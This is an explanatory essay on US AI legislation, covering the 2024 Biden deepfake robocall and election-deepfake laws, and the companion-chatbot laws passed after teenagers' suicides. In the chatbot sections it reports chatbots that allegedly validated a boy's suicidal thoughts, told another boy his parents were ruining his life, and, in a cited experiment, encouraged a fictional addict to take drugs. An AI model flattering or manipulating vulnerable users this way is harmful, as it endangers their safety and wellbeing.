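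Legislating quickly favoured rules about what people do with AI tools over rules about the tools themselves. It is easy to add "or views" to an existing offence, but much harder to define when the maker of a general-purpose chatbot has done enough to prevent abuse. The EU spent several months on that question and still needed guidelines. The same preference extends well beyond deepfakes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen other places without a leading AI developer. It found that prohibitions on what somebody does with a system were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do. Prohibitions on use generally let the authorities act only after somebody has misused the system, by which time a victim of a sexual deepfake has already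 been harmed.

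## What did the fake Biden phone call of January 2024 change?

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democratic voters there got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice said "What a bunch of malarkey", one of his favourite phrases, and told them to save their vote for November, although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election.

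The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies and broadcasters, reconstructs the scheme. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and emailed it to a New Orleans magician at 8:57 on Saturday morning. By 10:13 the magician had sent back two recorded versions made with ElevenLabs software. Kramer's father paid the magician $150 on his son's behalf. The next evening a calling company placed 9,581 calls. Caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a campaign to write Biden's name on the ballot. Strangers began calling the former chair back during dinner.

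Kramer kept quiet for a month, until the magician went to the press. He then said he had wanted to show the country why it needed rules on AI. His behaviour at the time fits that account poorly, since he had told the magician that nobody could trace the call, and the magician said Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer could still have wanted a scandal without wanting to be caught. He had also worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, though he said the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the calls.

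### A ruling in eighteen days

On 8 February the FCC announced that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which forbids most calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has agreed to them. The commission could act quickly because it only had to interpret a word in an existing law.

The FCC had also done most of the work on its ruling before the call. The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), recounts that the commission opened an inquiry in November 2023 and suggested then that the 1991 law covered cloned voices. On 16 January, five days before the calls, 26 state attorneys general urged the commission to adopt that reading, which no commenter opposed. The ruling mentions New Hampshire only in a footnote, although one commissioner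 discussed the call in a separate statement. The incident probably sped up a decision that the FCC was about to make anyway.

The ruling also changed less than its timing suggests. Kramer's message was a recording, so the 1991 law would have covered it even if a human impressionist had recorded it. The ruling matters more for AI systems that converse with whoever answers, because a company might otherwise have argued that such a system was equivalent to a live caller.

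### Fines, a trial and a lawsuit

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids displaying a false number to defraud or cause harm. The commission verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the commission never accused Kramer of breaking the 1991 law it had just interpreted. He could have owed the same fine if he had read the message in his own voice. Lingo Telecom, which put many of the calls onto the phone network, settled for $1 million.

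The authorities had less success in the criminal case, where a jury acquitted Kramer of all charges in June 2025, as Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges*. The day after the messages went out, New Hampshire's attorney general called them an apparent attempt to suppress votes (New Hampshire Department of Justice, 2024). In May 2024 he charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each with a maximum of seven years in prison, and 11 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate.

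Kramer's lawyers argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the state's early primary was a meaningless straw poll, which the Democratic National Committee had refused to sanction. They also argued that he hadn't impersonated a candidate, because Biden hadn't entered the primary and the message never gave his name. Juries don't explain their verdicts, but the case shows how an existing offence may not fit unexpected facts. Kramer told Ramer that he wouldn't pay the FCC's fine.

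The League of Women Voters and three voters won a civil suit against Kramer in federal court, which found that he had violated the Voting Rights Act, the 1991 phone law and two state laws. The court awarded the voters damages and barred him from running such calls anywhere in the country. The League calls the result an important precedent, but no judge has had to weigh a defence because Kramer never appeared in court.

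### The wave of state laws

Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns for rules on election deepfakes, records every state bill on the subject in its *Tracker*. The following figures use its *Tracker* to count states by the year each first enacted such a law, up to October 2026.

| Year | States legislating for the first time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 (Texas, California) | 2 |
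| 2020–22 | 0 | 2 |
| 2023 | 3 (Minnesota, Washington, Michigan) | 5 |
| 2024 | 16 | 21 |
| 2025 | 7 | 28 |
| 2026 | 5 | 33 |

Ryan (2026), in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, also counted 33 states in July, including two that no longer have a law in effect. Massachusetts let its law expire in February 2025, and a court struck down Hawaii's.

The jump in 2024 looks like the effect of a focusing event. Six states enacted their first law in March alone, within ten weeks of the call, and New Hampshire enacted two that summer. But 2024 was also the first presidential election year since the release of ChatGPT, and legislators had reason to worry even without Kramer's call. Bills in Illinois, New York, New Jersey and Wisconsin predated it. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025), in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*, analysed 319 state bills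 on deepfakes of all kinds and also found a surge in 2024, which a call about a primary can't fully explain. A fairer test would compare how bills introduced just before and just after 21 January fared, but the tracker gives no introduction date for most of the laws enacted that year.

Texas and California are the clearest evidence that states didn't need an incident to legislate. Both passed laws in 2019, more than four years before the call, because of what deepfakes might do to an election.

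### Labels and bans

Most of these laws let campaigns use deepfakes if they label them. Montana's SB 25, from 2025, has a typical design but is fairly tough on repeat offenders. According to R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025), a candidate shown in an unlabelled deepfake can ask a court to stop its distribution. The state's election regulator can fine the person responsible up to $500 for a first violation, and someone who keeps violating the law can eventually face two years in prison.

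Other laws ban deceptive deepfakes even if they are labeled, often for a set period before the vote. Texas's SB 751 applies during the last 30 days and covers only video, so a cloned voice on the telephone wouldn't violate it. Minnesota's ban lasts 90 days, the most common period among state laws with a time limit, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*.

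Ryan counts only four states that have a ban with no exception for labelled material. R Street thinks legislators prefer labels because the First Amendment protects political speech so strongly. Courts have since blocked some of the stricter laws. But labels suit advertisers who publish under their own names. Kramer hid his identity by using somebody else's phone number, and he would have been unlikely to add a notice that the president's voice was fake.

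R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, objects to labels as well. It argues that if voters learn to distrust labelled material, they may trust unlabelled material more, including ordinary lies. It also worries about officials deciding which political messages are deceptive. Many states have reduced that risk by exempting satire and news reports.

### Why Washington produced no equivalent

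Senator Amy Klobuchar, who also sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, had two election bills before the Senate in 2024. One, written with the Republican Josh Hawley, would have banned deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates. The other would have required labels on political advertisements made substantially with AI. A Senate committee approved each bill by 9 votes to 2 in May, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2024), a group that supported them.

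On 31 July Klobuchar asked the whole Senate to pass the bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. She cited the New Hampshire call and the 18 states that by her count had already acted, and said that OpenAI and Microsoft supported the ban. Deb Fischer, the committee's senior Republican, objected that the ban was too broad and that its vague terms would chill protected speech (Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 2770* (2024)). She also blocked the labelling bill, calling it a new federal burden on speech (Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875* (2024)).

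Fischer also complained that both bills reused parts of older, partisan election bills. That may have mattered as much as the wording, because the parties already disagree about federal regulation of campaign advertising in a way they don't about child safety. State legislators avoided this problem. Public Citizen reports that such laws had support from both parties in every state that has passed one.

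The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, had a chance to act without Congress. In 2023, Public Citizen asked it to declare that the existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covered deepfakes. The commissioners first deadlocked over whether to invite comments, then invited them and received more than 2,000. In September 2024 they voted 3 to 1, with two abstentions, against making a new rule, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, from the political consultants' trade association AAPC. They instead issued guidance that the ban applies regardless of the technology used.

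That guidance does little about calls like Kramer's. The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the ban covers candidates and their agents who damage an opponent by pretending to speak for that opponent, and anyone who poses as a campaign to raise money. Kramer asked for no money and denied making the calls for a candidate. Most commissioners seemed to believe they lacked the authority to go further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024).

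The FCC tried a third approach that July, proposing that broadcasters announce on air when a political advertisement contained AI-generated material. The FEC's chairman, Sean Cooksey, had already objected that such a rule would intrude on his agency's jurisdiction and confuse people before the election. Donald Trump won the presidency while the FCC was still working on its AI rules, and by mid-2025 Ramer saw signs that the agency would loosen regulation instead. As of June 2026, there was still no federal law regulating AI-generated material in political advertisements, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

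By then the FEC couldn't adopt a rule because it had lacked enough members to make decisions since 1 May 2025 (FEC, *Notice of Lack of Quorum*, 2026). It still lacked them during the midterm elections, and a Senate committee didn't approve two nominees until 1 December 2026 (Greenwood, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, 2026).

### Fear of a harm and harm done

There is little sign that the call changed many votes, and Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate. The caller ID law requires proof of what the caller intended, so the FCC didn't have to find anyone who had stayed at home. The call did some harm, because it misled people about their right to vote and the former party chair spent the next day correcting the message, but the harm was small compared with what happened to the schoolgirls in Texas and New Jersey.

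The rest of the 2024 campaign was also calmer than many people had expected. Early in 2025, R Street found little evidence that AI had affected it on the scale they had feared. R Street opposes these laws, so it has some reason to play down the danger. But Klobuchar, who had good reason to stress it, gave fairly modest examples in July 2024: fake images of Trump hugging the health official Anthony Fauci, a fake video of Senator Elizabeth Warren, and a parody of Kamala Harris that Elon Musk had posted. She didn't name an election that any of them had swung.

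Legislators in 2024 were therefore responding mainly to what the call suggested might happen in November. It had shown that a magician could make a passable imitation of Biden's voice in little more than an hour for $150. The episode falls between a concrete harm story and a warning, because the call had reached real people but the harm that worried legislators had not yet happened.

Fear may have been enough to pass laws on election deepfakes for reasons that don't apply to most warnings about AI. An election has a fixed date, so a legislature that waits until the next session has missed it. Legislators are also candidates, so they could be faked themselves. A labelling rule costs the state and the AI companies very little.

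Fear also seems to have driven less legislation after the 2024 election, though the yearly totals exaggerate the decline because fewer states were left to act. Of the 45 states without an election deepfake law at the start of 2024, 16 passed one that year, or 36%. Among the states still without one, the share was 24% in 2025 and 23% in 2026, even though 2026 was an election year. Vetoes blocked some laws, including two bills in Louisiana in 2024 and two in Virginia in 2025. A federal court's October 2024 order against California's ban may have made other legislatures more cautious.

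Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) found that the number of states with a law on sexual deepfakes rose from 32 to 45 in the first half of 2025. Thirteen of the 18 states without such a law passed one, compared with seven of the 29 that had no law on election deepfakes. Free-speech doctrine partly explains the gap, because a state takes less legal risk in restricting fake nudes than in restricting political messages. But sexual deepfakes also kept harming new victims in 2025, while the 2024 election had passed without the disaster legislators feared.

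## How did teenagers' deaths lead to laws on companion chatbots?

States began to act on companion chatbots after a boy had died and his mother had sued, whereas legislators regulated election deepfakes mostly because of what might happen. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with a character on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. Adam Raine died in California in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August.

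The two suits make nearly identical legal claims, according to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*. Both allege that the companies designed a defective product, failed to warn people about it, marketed it deceptively and acted negligently. Garcia said addictive design and sexual content had drawn her son in. The Raines say ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family.

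ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous* reports that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's claims on undisclosed terms, so no court will rule on them. Character.AI offered the family its sympathy and had already stopped American minors from holding open-ended chats. OpenAI made ChatGPT more restrictive after Raine's death, but in November 2025 it denied in court that the chatbot had caused his death. The company blamed misuse of its product and said ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The Raines' suit was still open at the end of 2025. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

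### Two light laws and a veto

New York legislated first, putting rules on "AI companions" into its state budget in spring 2025. Since 5 November 2025, companies have had to tell users that they are talking to AI, look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer people to crisis services. The penalty is up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). The budget passed before the Raines sued, so their son's case can't explain this law. The vote is also weak evidence of how much legislators cared about the chatbot rules, since rejecting them would have meant reopening the budget.

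The link between a death and a law is clearer in California. State senators introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia's suit. Its main author, Steve Padilla, cited her son's death as a reason for the bill, and Garcia testified for it at several hearings. In August, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about Adam Raine, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. The bill passed the Assembly 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3 in September, and Newsom signed it on 13 October.

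By then the bill was much weaker. An earlier version, which the California State Assembly analysed, required regular outside audits and tried to stop companies from manipulating users emotionally to keep them talking. Later amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, exempted smart speakers and some video games, and limited the three-hourly reminders to users whom the company knows to be minors. Some supporters then withdrew. The publicity about Raine didn't bring back the audits, so it seems to have improved the bill's chances of passing more than it strengthened its provisions.

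Hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote it, and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media sponsored it. The bill would have kept companion chatbots from anyone under 18 unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviours. California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) lists these behaviours, which include encouraging self-harm, having sexual conversations, offering unsupervised therapy, and flattering a child's beliefs at the expense of accuracy or safety.

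An industry coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected that no general-purpose chatbot could meet this test. Weight-loss advice that helps most people might encourage another user's eating disorder, for example, and the chatbot can't know about the disorder unless the user mentions it. The coalition argued that the only safe course would be to exclude everyone under 18. Newsom accepted this argument, writing that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He promised to develop another bill the next year.

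Supporters of the two bills cited the same deaths to Governor Newsom in the same weeks. He signed the one that required companies to add notices and a crisis protocol, and vetoed the one that might have made them lose all their teenage users. The title of Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* gives an obvious explanation, but the industry's point about "foreseeably capable" was fair, because almost any chatbot can foreseeably go wrong once in millions of conversations.

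### The wave of 2026

By mid-May 2026, legislators in 33 states had introduced or carried over chatbot bills and six states had enacted laws that year, according to Pluribus News' *Teen harms fuel wave of laws targeting AI companions*. WashU Law lists new statutes in Washington, Oregon, Idaho, Nebraska and Tennessee, where the law covers AI and mental health. Democrats control Washington and Oregon, and Republicans control the other three states. By July, 12 states had some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

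Neither Setzer nor Raine lived in any of those five states, so their cases apparently mattered well beyond Florida and California. The technology alone probably doesn't explain the laws, because the companion app Replika had been available since 2017 without prompting a comparable wave of legislation. But by 2025 far more teenagers were using such products, and legislators had two statutes to copy. The definition of a companion chatbot in AB 1064 came from New York.

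President Trump's executive order, which made an exception for child safety, may also have helped. Brian McGinnis, a privacy lawyer, told the ABA Journal that he expected the order to push states towards narrower bills about specific harms, and suggested that few people would oppose "giving kids more protection online."

California legislators continued to cite Raine's case. "What happened to Adam Raine is not an edge case; it is a warning," Bauer-Kahan said in an April statement from Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's office (2026). She, Padilla and Wicks combined their efforts in SB 1119, which they named Adam's Law. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4.

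Newsom signed the chatbot law on 10 September 2026, along with 12 other bills on children and technology, while Maria Raine held a photograph of her son. Another bill places a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16. The stories behind it included plush toys that told children how to light matches (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*). Much of the package concerned social media. One law bars "addictive" features for users under 16, and another makes large platforms liable for up to $1 million per child if their negligence harms children. Weeks earlier, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle a suit by 29 states over its effects on children (Associated Press, 2026, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*). The chatbot law thus came at the end of a much longer campaign against social media companies.

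Adam's Law took up much of what Newsom had vetoed. The vetoed bill would have let a company offer only chatbots that weren't foreseeably capable of the listed behaviour, whereas Adam's Law requires it to take "reasonable measures" to prevent that behaviour. One bad answer therefore doesn't by itself show that a company has broken the law. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that OpenAI, which the Raines are suing, supported the law named after their son. The change in the test probably helps explain that support.

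New York followed on 28 October, when Governor Kathy Hochul, a week from an election, signed a ban on 12 kinds of "unsafe" chatbot features for minors. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. At the signing, Hochul read from a letter by a Californian mother whose sixteen-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Gioino (2026), in *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'*, quotes Hochul as saying there had been "too many tragic incidents".

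### What the laws require

The provisions fall into seven types, and many states have adopted only the first few.

| Type of rule | What companies must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users that they are talking to AI | New York (2025), SB 243 |
| Crisis protocol | Refer users who mention suicide or self-harm to a helpline | Oregon, Washington, Idaho, Nebraska, Georgia, Iowa |
| Limits on content | Keep sexual material and encouragement of self-harm from minors | New Hampshire, Adam's Law |
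| Limits on emotional design | Avoid false claims of feeling, heavy flattery or unpredictable rewards | New York (2026), Adam's Law, Colorado's HB 1263 |
| Therapy rules | Follow professional standards for mental-health services | Illinois, Nevada, Utah |
| Age checks and parental controls | Find out who is a child and let parents change settings | Adam's Law; New York (2026) for age checks |
| Assessment and audit | Test for risks before release and hire an outside auditor | Adam's Law |

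A hypothetical case shows how far a light law differs from a strict one. A fifteen-year-old in California talks to a companion chatbot from six until ten one evening and says she has thought about suicide.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots lightly. Companies must have a protocol for referring users of any age who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them that the chatbot is AI, and every three hours during a continuing conversation it must remind them of this and suggest a break. It must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from showing known minors sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. The company doesn't have to send the reminders to a teenager who gave a false age if it doesn't know they are a minor. The law doesn't limit how long minors can chat, even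 when the company knows their age.

Most of Adam's Law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), applies from July 2027. Chatbot companies must then use an age signal from the user's device or app store, or give every user the protections meant for children. By default, a child's sessions end after an hour and total use is limited to two hours a day, though a parent can change these settings. The chatbot can't draw on earlier conversations or send the child push notifications. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop it from expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

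If the company decides that a child is in imminent danger, it can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, provided this wouldn't put the child at risk, or give the child a quick way to connect directly with a helpline. It must alert parents only if it later learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, and then only where practicable, although news reports described the law as requiring companies to alert parents.

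Adam's Law is the stricter of the two laws, but it makes private claims harder than SB 243 does. Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can claim at least $1,000 per violation. Under Adam's Law, a family can claim only for actual harm, with no minimum, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Adam's Law gives public prosecutors more power. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent mistake that affected 10,000 children could cost a company $50 million. The law also requires companies to assess the risks before releasing a new chatbot and, from 2029, to hire independent auditors every two years. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from the audits until 2032.

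Adam's Law also appears to leave a gap in protections in the first half of 2027. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors. The deletion would normally take effect on 1 January, as California laws do, but most of the replacements start six months later. Until then, California would not require three-hourly reminders for teenagers, though it would still require the crisis protocol for all users.

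### Congress has many bills and no law

In October 2025, a month after Matthew Raine's testimony, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act. It would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify users' ages and create criminal penalties. Public Knowledge thinks the bill's definition would cover almost any modern chatbot, because it includes systems whose responses the developer hasn't fully determined in advance. The bill had not reached the Senate floor by spring 2026.

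The House acted first, passing a much milder rule on 29 June 2026 as part of the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety. The vote was 267 to 117, a little over the two-thirds its fast-track procedure required. The package would make chatbots disclose that they are AI, which New York and California already require. It doesn't preempt state AI laws, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026), though 44 state attorneys general warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger protections.

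The main dispute between the House and the Senate is an older one about social media, and it is holding up chatbot rules that few members opposed. Senators from both parties want platforms to have a "duty of care", an obligation to design their products with children's safety in mind, which the House left out of its package. The Senate passed its own version by 91 votes to 3 in 2024. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, called the House package "bad legislation with a good title".

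Senators have also proposed narrower chatbot bills. The CHATBOT Act, which Ted Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications. In July, Jon Husted and Andy Kim proposed the CHAT Act 2.0, which treats companion chatbots differently from general-purpose ones. In late October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. Any of these bills that hasn't passed by January will lapse. The two deaths gave Hawley and Blumenthal a subject they could agree on, but didn't settle which of their colleagues' bills should pass.

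### Age checks and privacy

A law that protects minors needs a way to identify them, and a company can't do that without checking adults too. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank usually sceptical of technology regulation, describes the trade-off. Asking users their age intrudes very little, but they can lie. Identity documents are more reliable, but users have to reveal who they are, and some adults have no documents. Software can estimate age, but it makes mistakes. ChatGPT already uses such software, and an adult it mistakes for a child has to send a selfie to correct the error.

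ITIF would prefer a "child flag" that parents can switch on once for a whole device. Adam's Law comes fairly close, since it relies on an age signal from the device or app store, although that system isn't optional for parents in the way ITIF wants. New York's law requires companies to offer at least one way to check age without government identification, and to delete the age data afterwards. If companies follow them, these rules address much of the privacy objection, but not the separate objection that adults should be able to read and talk without proving their age, which matters more in court.

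### Could the laws cut teenagers off from help?

Some teenagers use chatbots because they have nobody else to talk to. ITIF cites a 2025 study in which one in eight adolescents used them for mental-health advice, and notes that shortages of mental-health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans. If companies respond to vague rules by blocking every conversation about depression, a lonely teenager may lose an imperfect source of help that was available at night.

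The drafters of Adam's Law tried to prevent this. The law lets chatbots give children suitable information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other dangers, and it forbids them to discourage a child from talking to a professional or a trusted adult. But it also restricts chatbots from encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support, and a cautious company may find it hard to tell that from kindness. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, which studies data protection, has the same worry about New York's law. She told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

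Companies can also avoid most of these questions by excluding children. Under Adam's Law, a company that does so must still check ages and publish how it checks them, but it is exempt from the time limits, risk assessments and audits. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because it might lead companies to ban minors, and his new law also gives them some reason to do so. Large companies that want teenage customers will probably keep serving them, but smaller ones may not. Character.AI had already decided to end open-ended chats for minors before any state required it.

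### Did the chatbots cause the deaths?

By May 2025, nearly three-quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, according to Common Sense Media. When so many people use a product, some who die by suicide will have used it whether or not it harmed them. Conversation records are stronger evidence than use alone, because they can show a chatbot encouraging a particular child. But they can't establish what the child would have done without the chatbot, and no court has decided that question in either of the two best-known cases.

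There is still little research on whole populations. A Common Sense Media survey found that about a third of teenage users had had negative experiences, such as discomfort at something a chatbot did. But the group sponsored AB 1064, and a survey can't establish that chatbots cause suicide. In a 2025 trial by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The participants chose how much to use it, though, so loneliness may have led to heavy use, and the trial included no children.

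Jodi Halpern, a Berkeley bioethicist who supported SB 243, drew an analogy with social media, saying that addiction to it had raised minors' risk of suicide and that companion chatbots appeared at least as addictive. Researchers still dispute the first claim, and the second needs its own evidence. The idea that chatbots can learn to please people in harmful ways has better support. The California Legislature cites an experiment in which a chatbot trained on user feedback encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take drugs because that was what he wanted to hear.

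How much this uncertainty matters depends on the rule. A helpline number costs little to display and does little harm if it appears unnecessarily, so a few serious cases are probably reason enough to require one. A two-hour daily limit affects every child who uses a chatbot, including those who use it happily, so requiring one should take better evidence than two lawsuits. The cases also give little reason to think the disclosure rules would have helped. Raine had started using ChatGPT for homework and Setzer's chatbot was named after a character from *Game of Thrones*, so both boys presumably knew they were talking to software.

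## How do parents and survivors turn a case into a bill?

California passed a law named after Adam Raine about seventeen months after he died. Families who get a law passed usually speak publicly, file a lawsuit that puts their evidence on record, find a sponsor with help from a lawyer or advocacy group, testify, and attend the signing. The order varies, some skip the lawsuit, and most families never get a bill.

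### From a family to a signing

Francesca Mani and her mother, Dorota, gave interviews about the fake nudes at Francesca's school. In January 2024 they appeared in Washington with Representative Joseph Morelle, who had already introduced a deepfake bill, and Tom Kean Jr., the Republican congressman for their town. Morelle's bill still failed, and New Jersey didn't pass its own law until April 2025. Elliston Berry had a better-placed ally in her own senator, Ted Cruz.

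Both girls could use a few pictures to show what had happened to them. In the chatbot cases, the evidence is a long private conversation, which a lawsuit can condense and make public. The Raines looked through Adam's phone expecting evidence of bullying but found his chats with ChatGPT. After they sued, Raine told senators that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in six months, six times as often as Adam had.

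Lawsuits don't always make the facts public. Megan Garcia's lawyers obtained her son's last messages to the chatbot, but Character.AI claimed them as trade secrets, and she still hadn't read them when she testified. Another mother, who sued under the name Jane Doe, said the company had forced her into private arbitration, citing terms that limited its liability to $100. But one public case can lead to others. Doe said that learning about Garcia had given her the courage to act.

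Advocates find sponsors mostly in private, where professionals have a large advantage over parents. When New York passed its chatbot bill, Common Sense Media credited its own "near-daily engagement with lawmakers", as well as its work with parents and the state's attorney general. Few families could keep that up, and parents don't usually know when a committee meets or how to draft an amendment.

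The family's presence at the signing helps show the public whom the law is for. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media, AI Chatbot Risks* (2026) includes a photograph of Maria Raine at a children's museum in Sausalito, sitting between two of the legislators whose bills Newsom signed that day.

### The Senate hearing of September 2025

Garcia, Doe and Matthew Raine testified on 16 September 2025, with a psychologist and Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, had asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to attend or send a representative, but nobody from Meta came. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI told the press that they were making their chatbots safer, according to NPR's *Their teenage sons died by suicide. Now they are sounding an alarm about AI chatbots*.

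Hawley displayed posters of messages that a chatbot had sent Doe's son. In one, the chatbot mocked Christians over a passage in the Bible, and in another it told the boy that his parents were ruining his life. Doe had described a churchgoing family that limited screen time and allowed him no social media, so her story gave Hawley, a conservative, reasons to act that had little to do with AI. Richard Durbin, a liberal Democrat and former trial lawyer, used the same testimony to argue that victims should be able to sue AI companies, and promised a bill that would allow it.

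Katie Britt, a Republican senator, then asked the witnesses for the one change they most wanted:

- Doe wanted companies to build in safeguards before releasing a product.
- Garcia wanted testing before release, access to the companies' research, and age checks that keep everyone under 18 off chatbots.
- Raine called parental controls the bare minimum and wanted chatbots to refuse conversations like his son's, even with adults.
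- Torney wanted "robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors".
- The psychologist, Mitch Prinstein, wanted reminders that chatbots aren't human, a ban on their posing as therapists, limits on the use of children's data, and rules on liability.

The GUARD Act, which Hawley introduced the next month, came closest to Torney's answer. That doesn't prove he shaped it, and Garcia had asked for something similar. But the parents' stories could have supported any of these remedies, so the choice was left to the senators and the people who advise them.

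### Who helps the families

Many of the organisations had already campaigned against social media companies. American charities generally don't have to publish their donors' names, so the last column is less precise than the others.

| Organisation | What it wants | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, which rates media for parents | No AI companions for minors, age checks, safety tests, company liability | Donations, grants and fees from companies that license its ratings |
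| ParentsTogether, a parents' network | Safer chatbots and social media; New York's RAISE Act | Donations and grants |
| Encode, which young activists founded | Laws on sexual deepfakes; frontier laws, including SB 53 | Donations and grants |
| The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies | Child-safety laws; the RAISE Act | At its launch, the Omidyar Network and the Economic Security Project |
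| Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm | Compensation and safer product design | A share of what its clients win |
| Tech Justice Law Project, a legal nonprofit | Court rulings that hold AI companies liable | Donations and grants |
| Fairplay, a children's advocacy group | A duty of care for platforms | Donations and grants; it refuses corporate money |

The two legal groups worked together on Garcia's case, and the Tech Justice Law Project also represents the Raines, alongside the law firm Edelson. The law firms have a financial interest in rules that make companies easier to sue. This can help families, but it may also lead the firms to favour lawsuits over remedies such as testing, which earn them no fees.

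The families have also become advocates. In *Written Testimony*, Raine (2025) identifies himself as Adam's father and as co-founder of the Adam Raine Foundation.

Organisations also use a case for purposes beyond the original bill. In Common Sense Media's *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose*, a teenage advocate cites the deepfake victims in New Jersey and Texas, without naming them, to argue against a federal moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The moratorium would also have affected state laws on frontier AI.

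### Why child safety works in a legislature

Durbin told the hearing that child safety online was one of the few issues that united the Senate Judiciary Committee, and he credited the families who had come to testify. He had reason to flatter them, but votes on such bills support his claim. California's 2026 law on addictive social media features passed both houses without a single vote against it, according to Common Sense Media. A legislator who opposes such a bill must explain that vote to parents at the next election, possibly with a bereaved mother in the room.

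A child is also harder to blame than a parent, and a September 2025 witness who had ignored her son's phone use would have been less useful to the bill's supporters. In a Utah poll that Deseret News reported in 2026, 80% of voters said that monitoring a child's use of AI was mainly the parents' responsibility, while 8% said it was mainly the companies'. This helps explain why Hawley had Doe go through the precautions she had taken. Richard Blumenthal also defended parents by comparing chatbots to a car with defective brakes, for which nobody would blame the driver.

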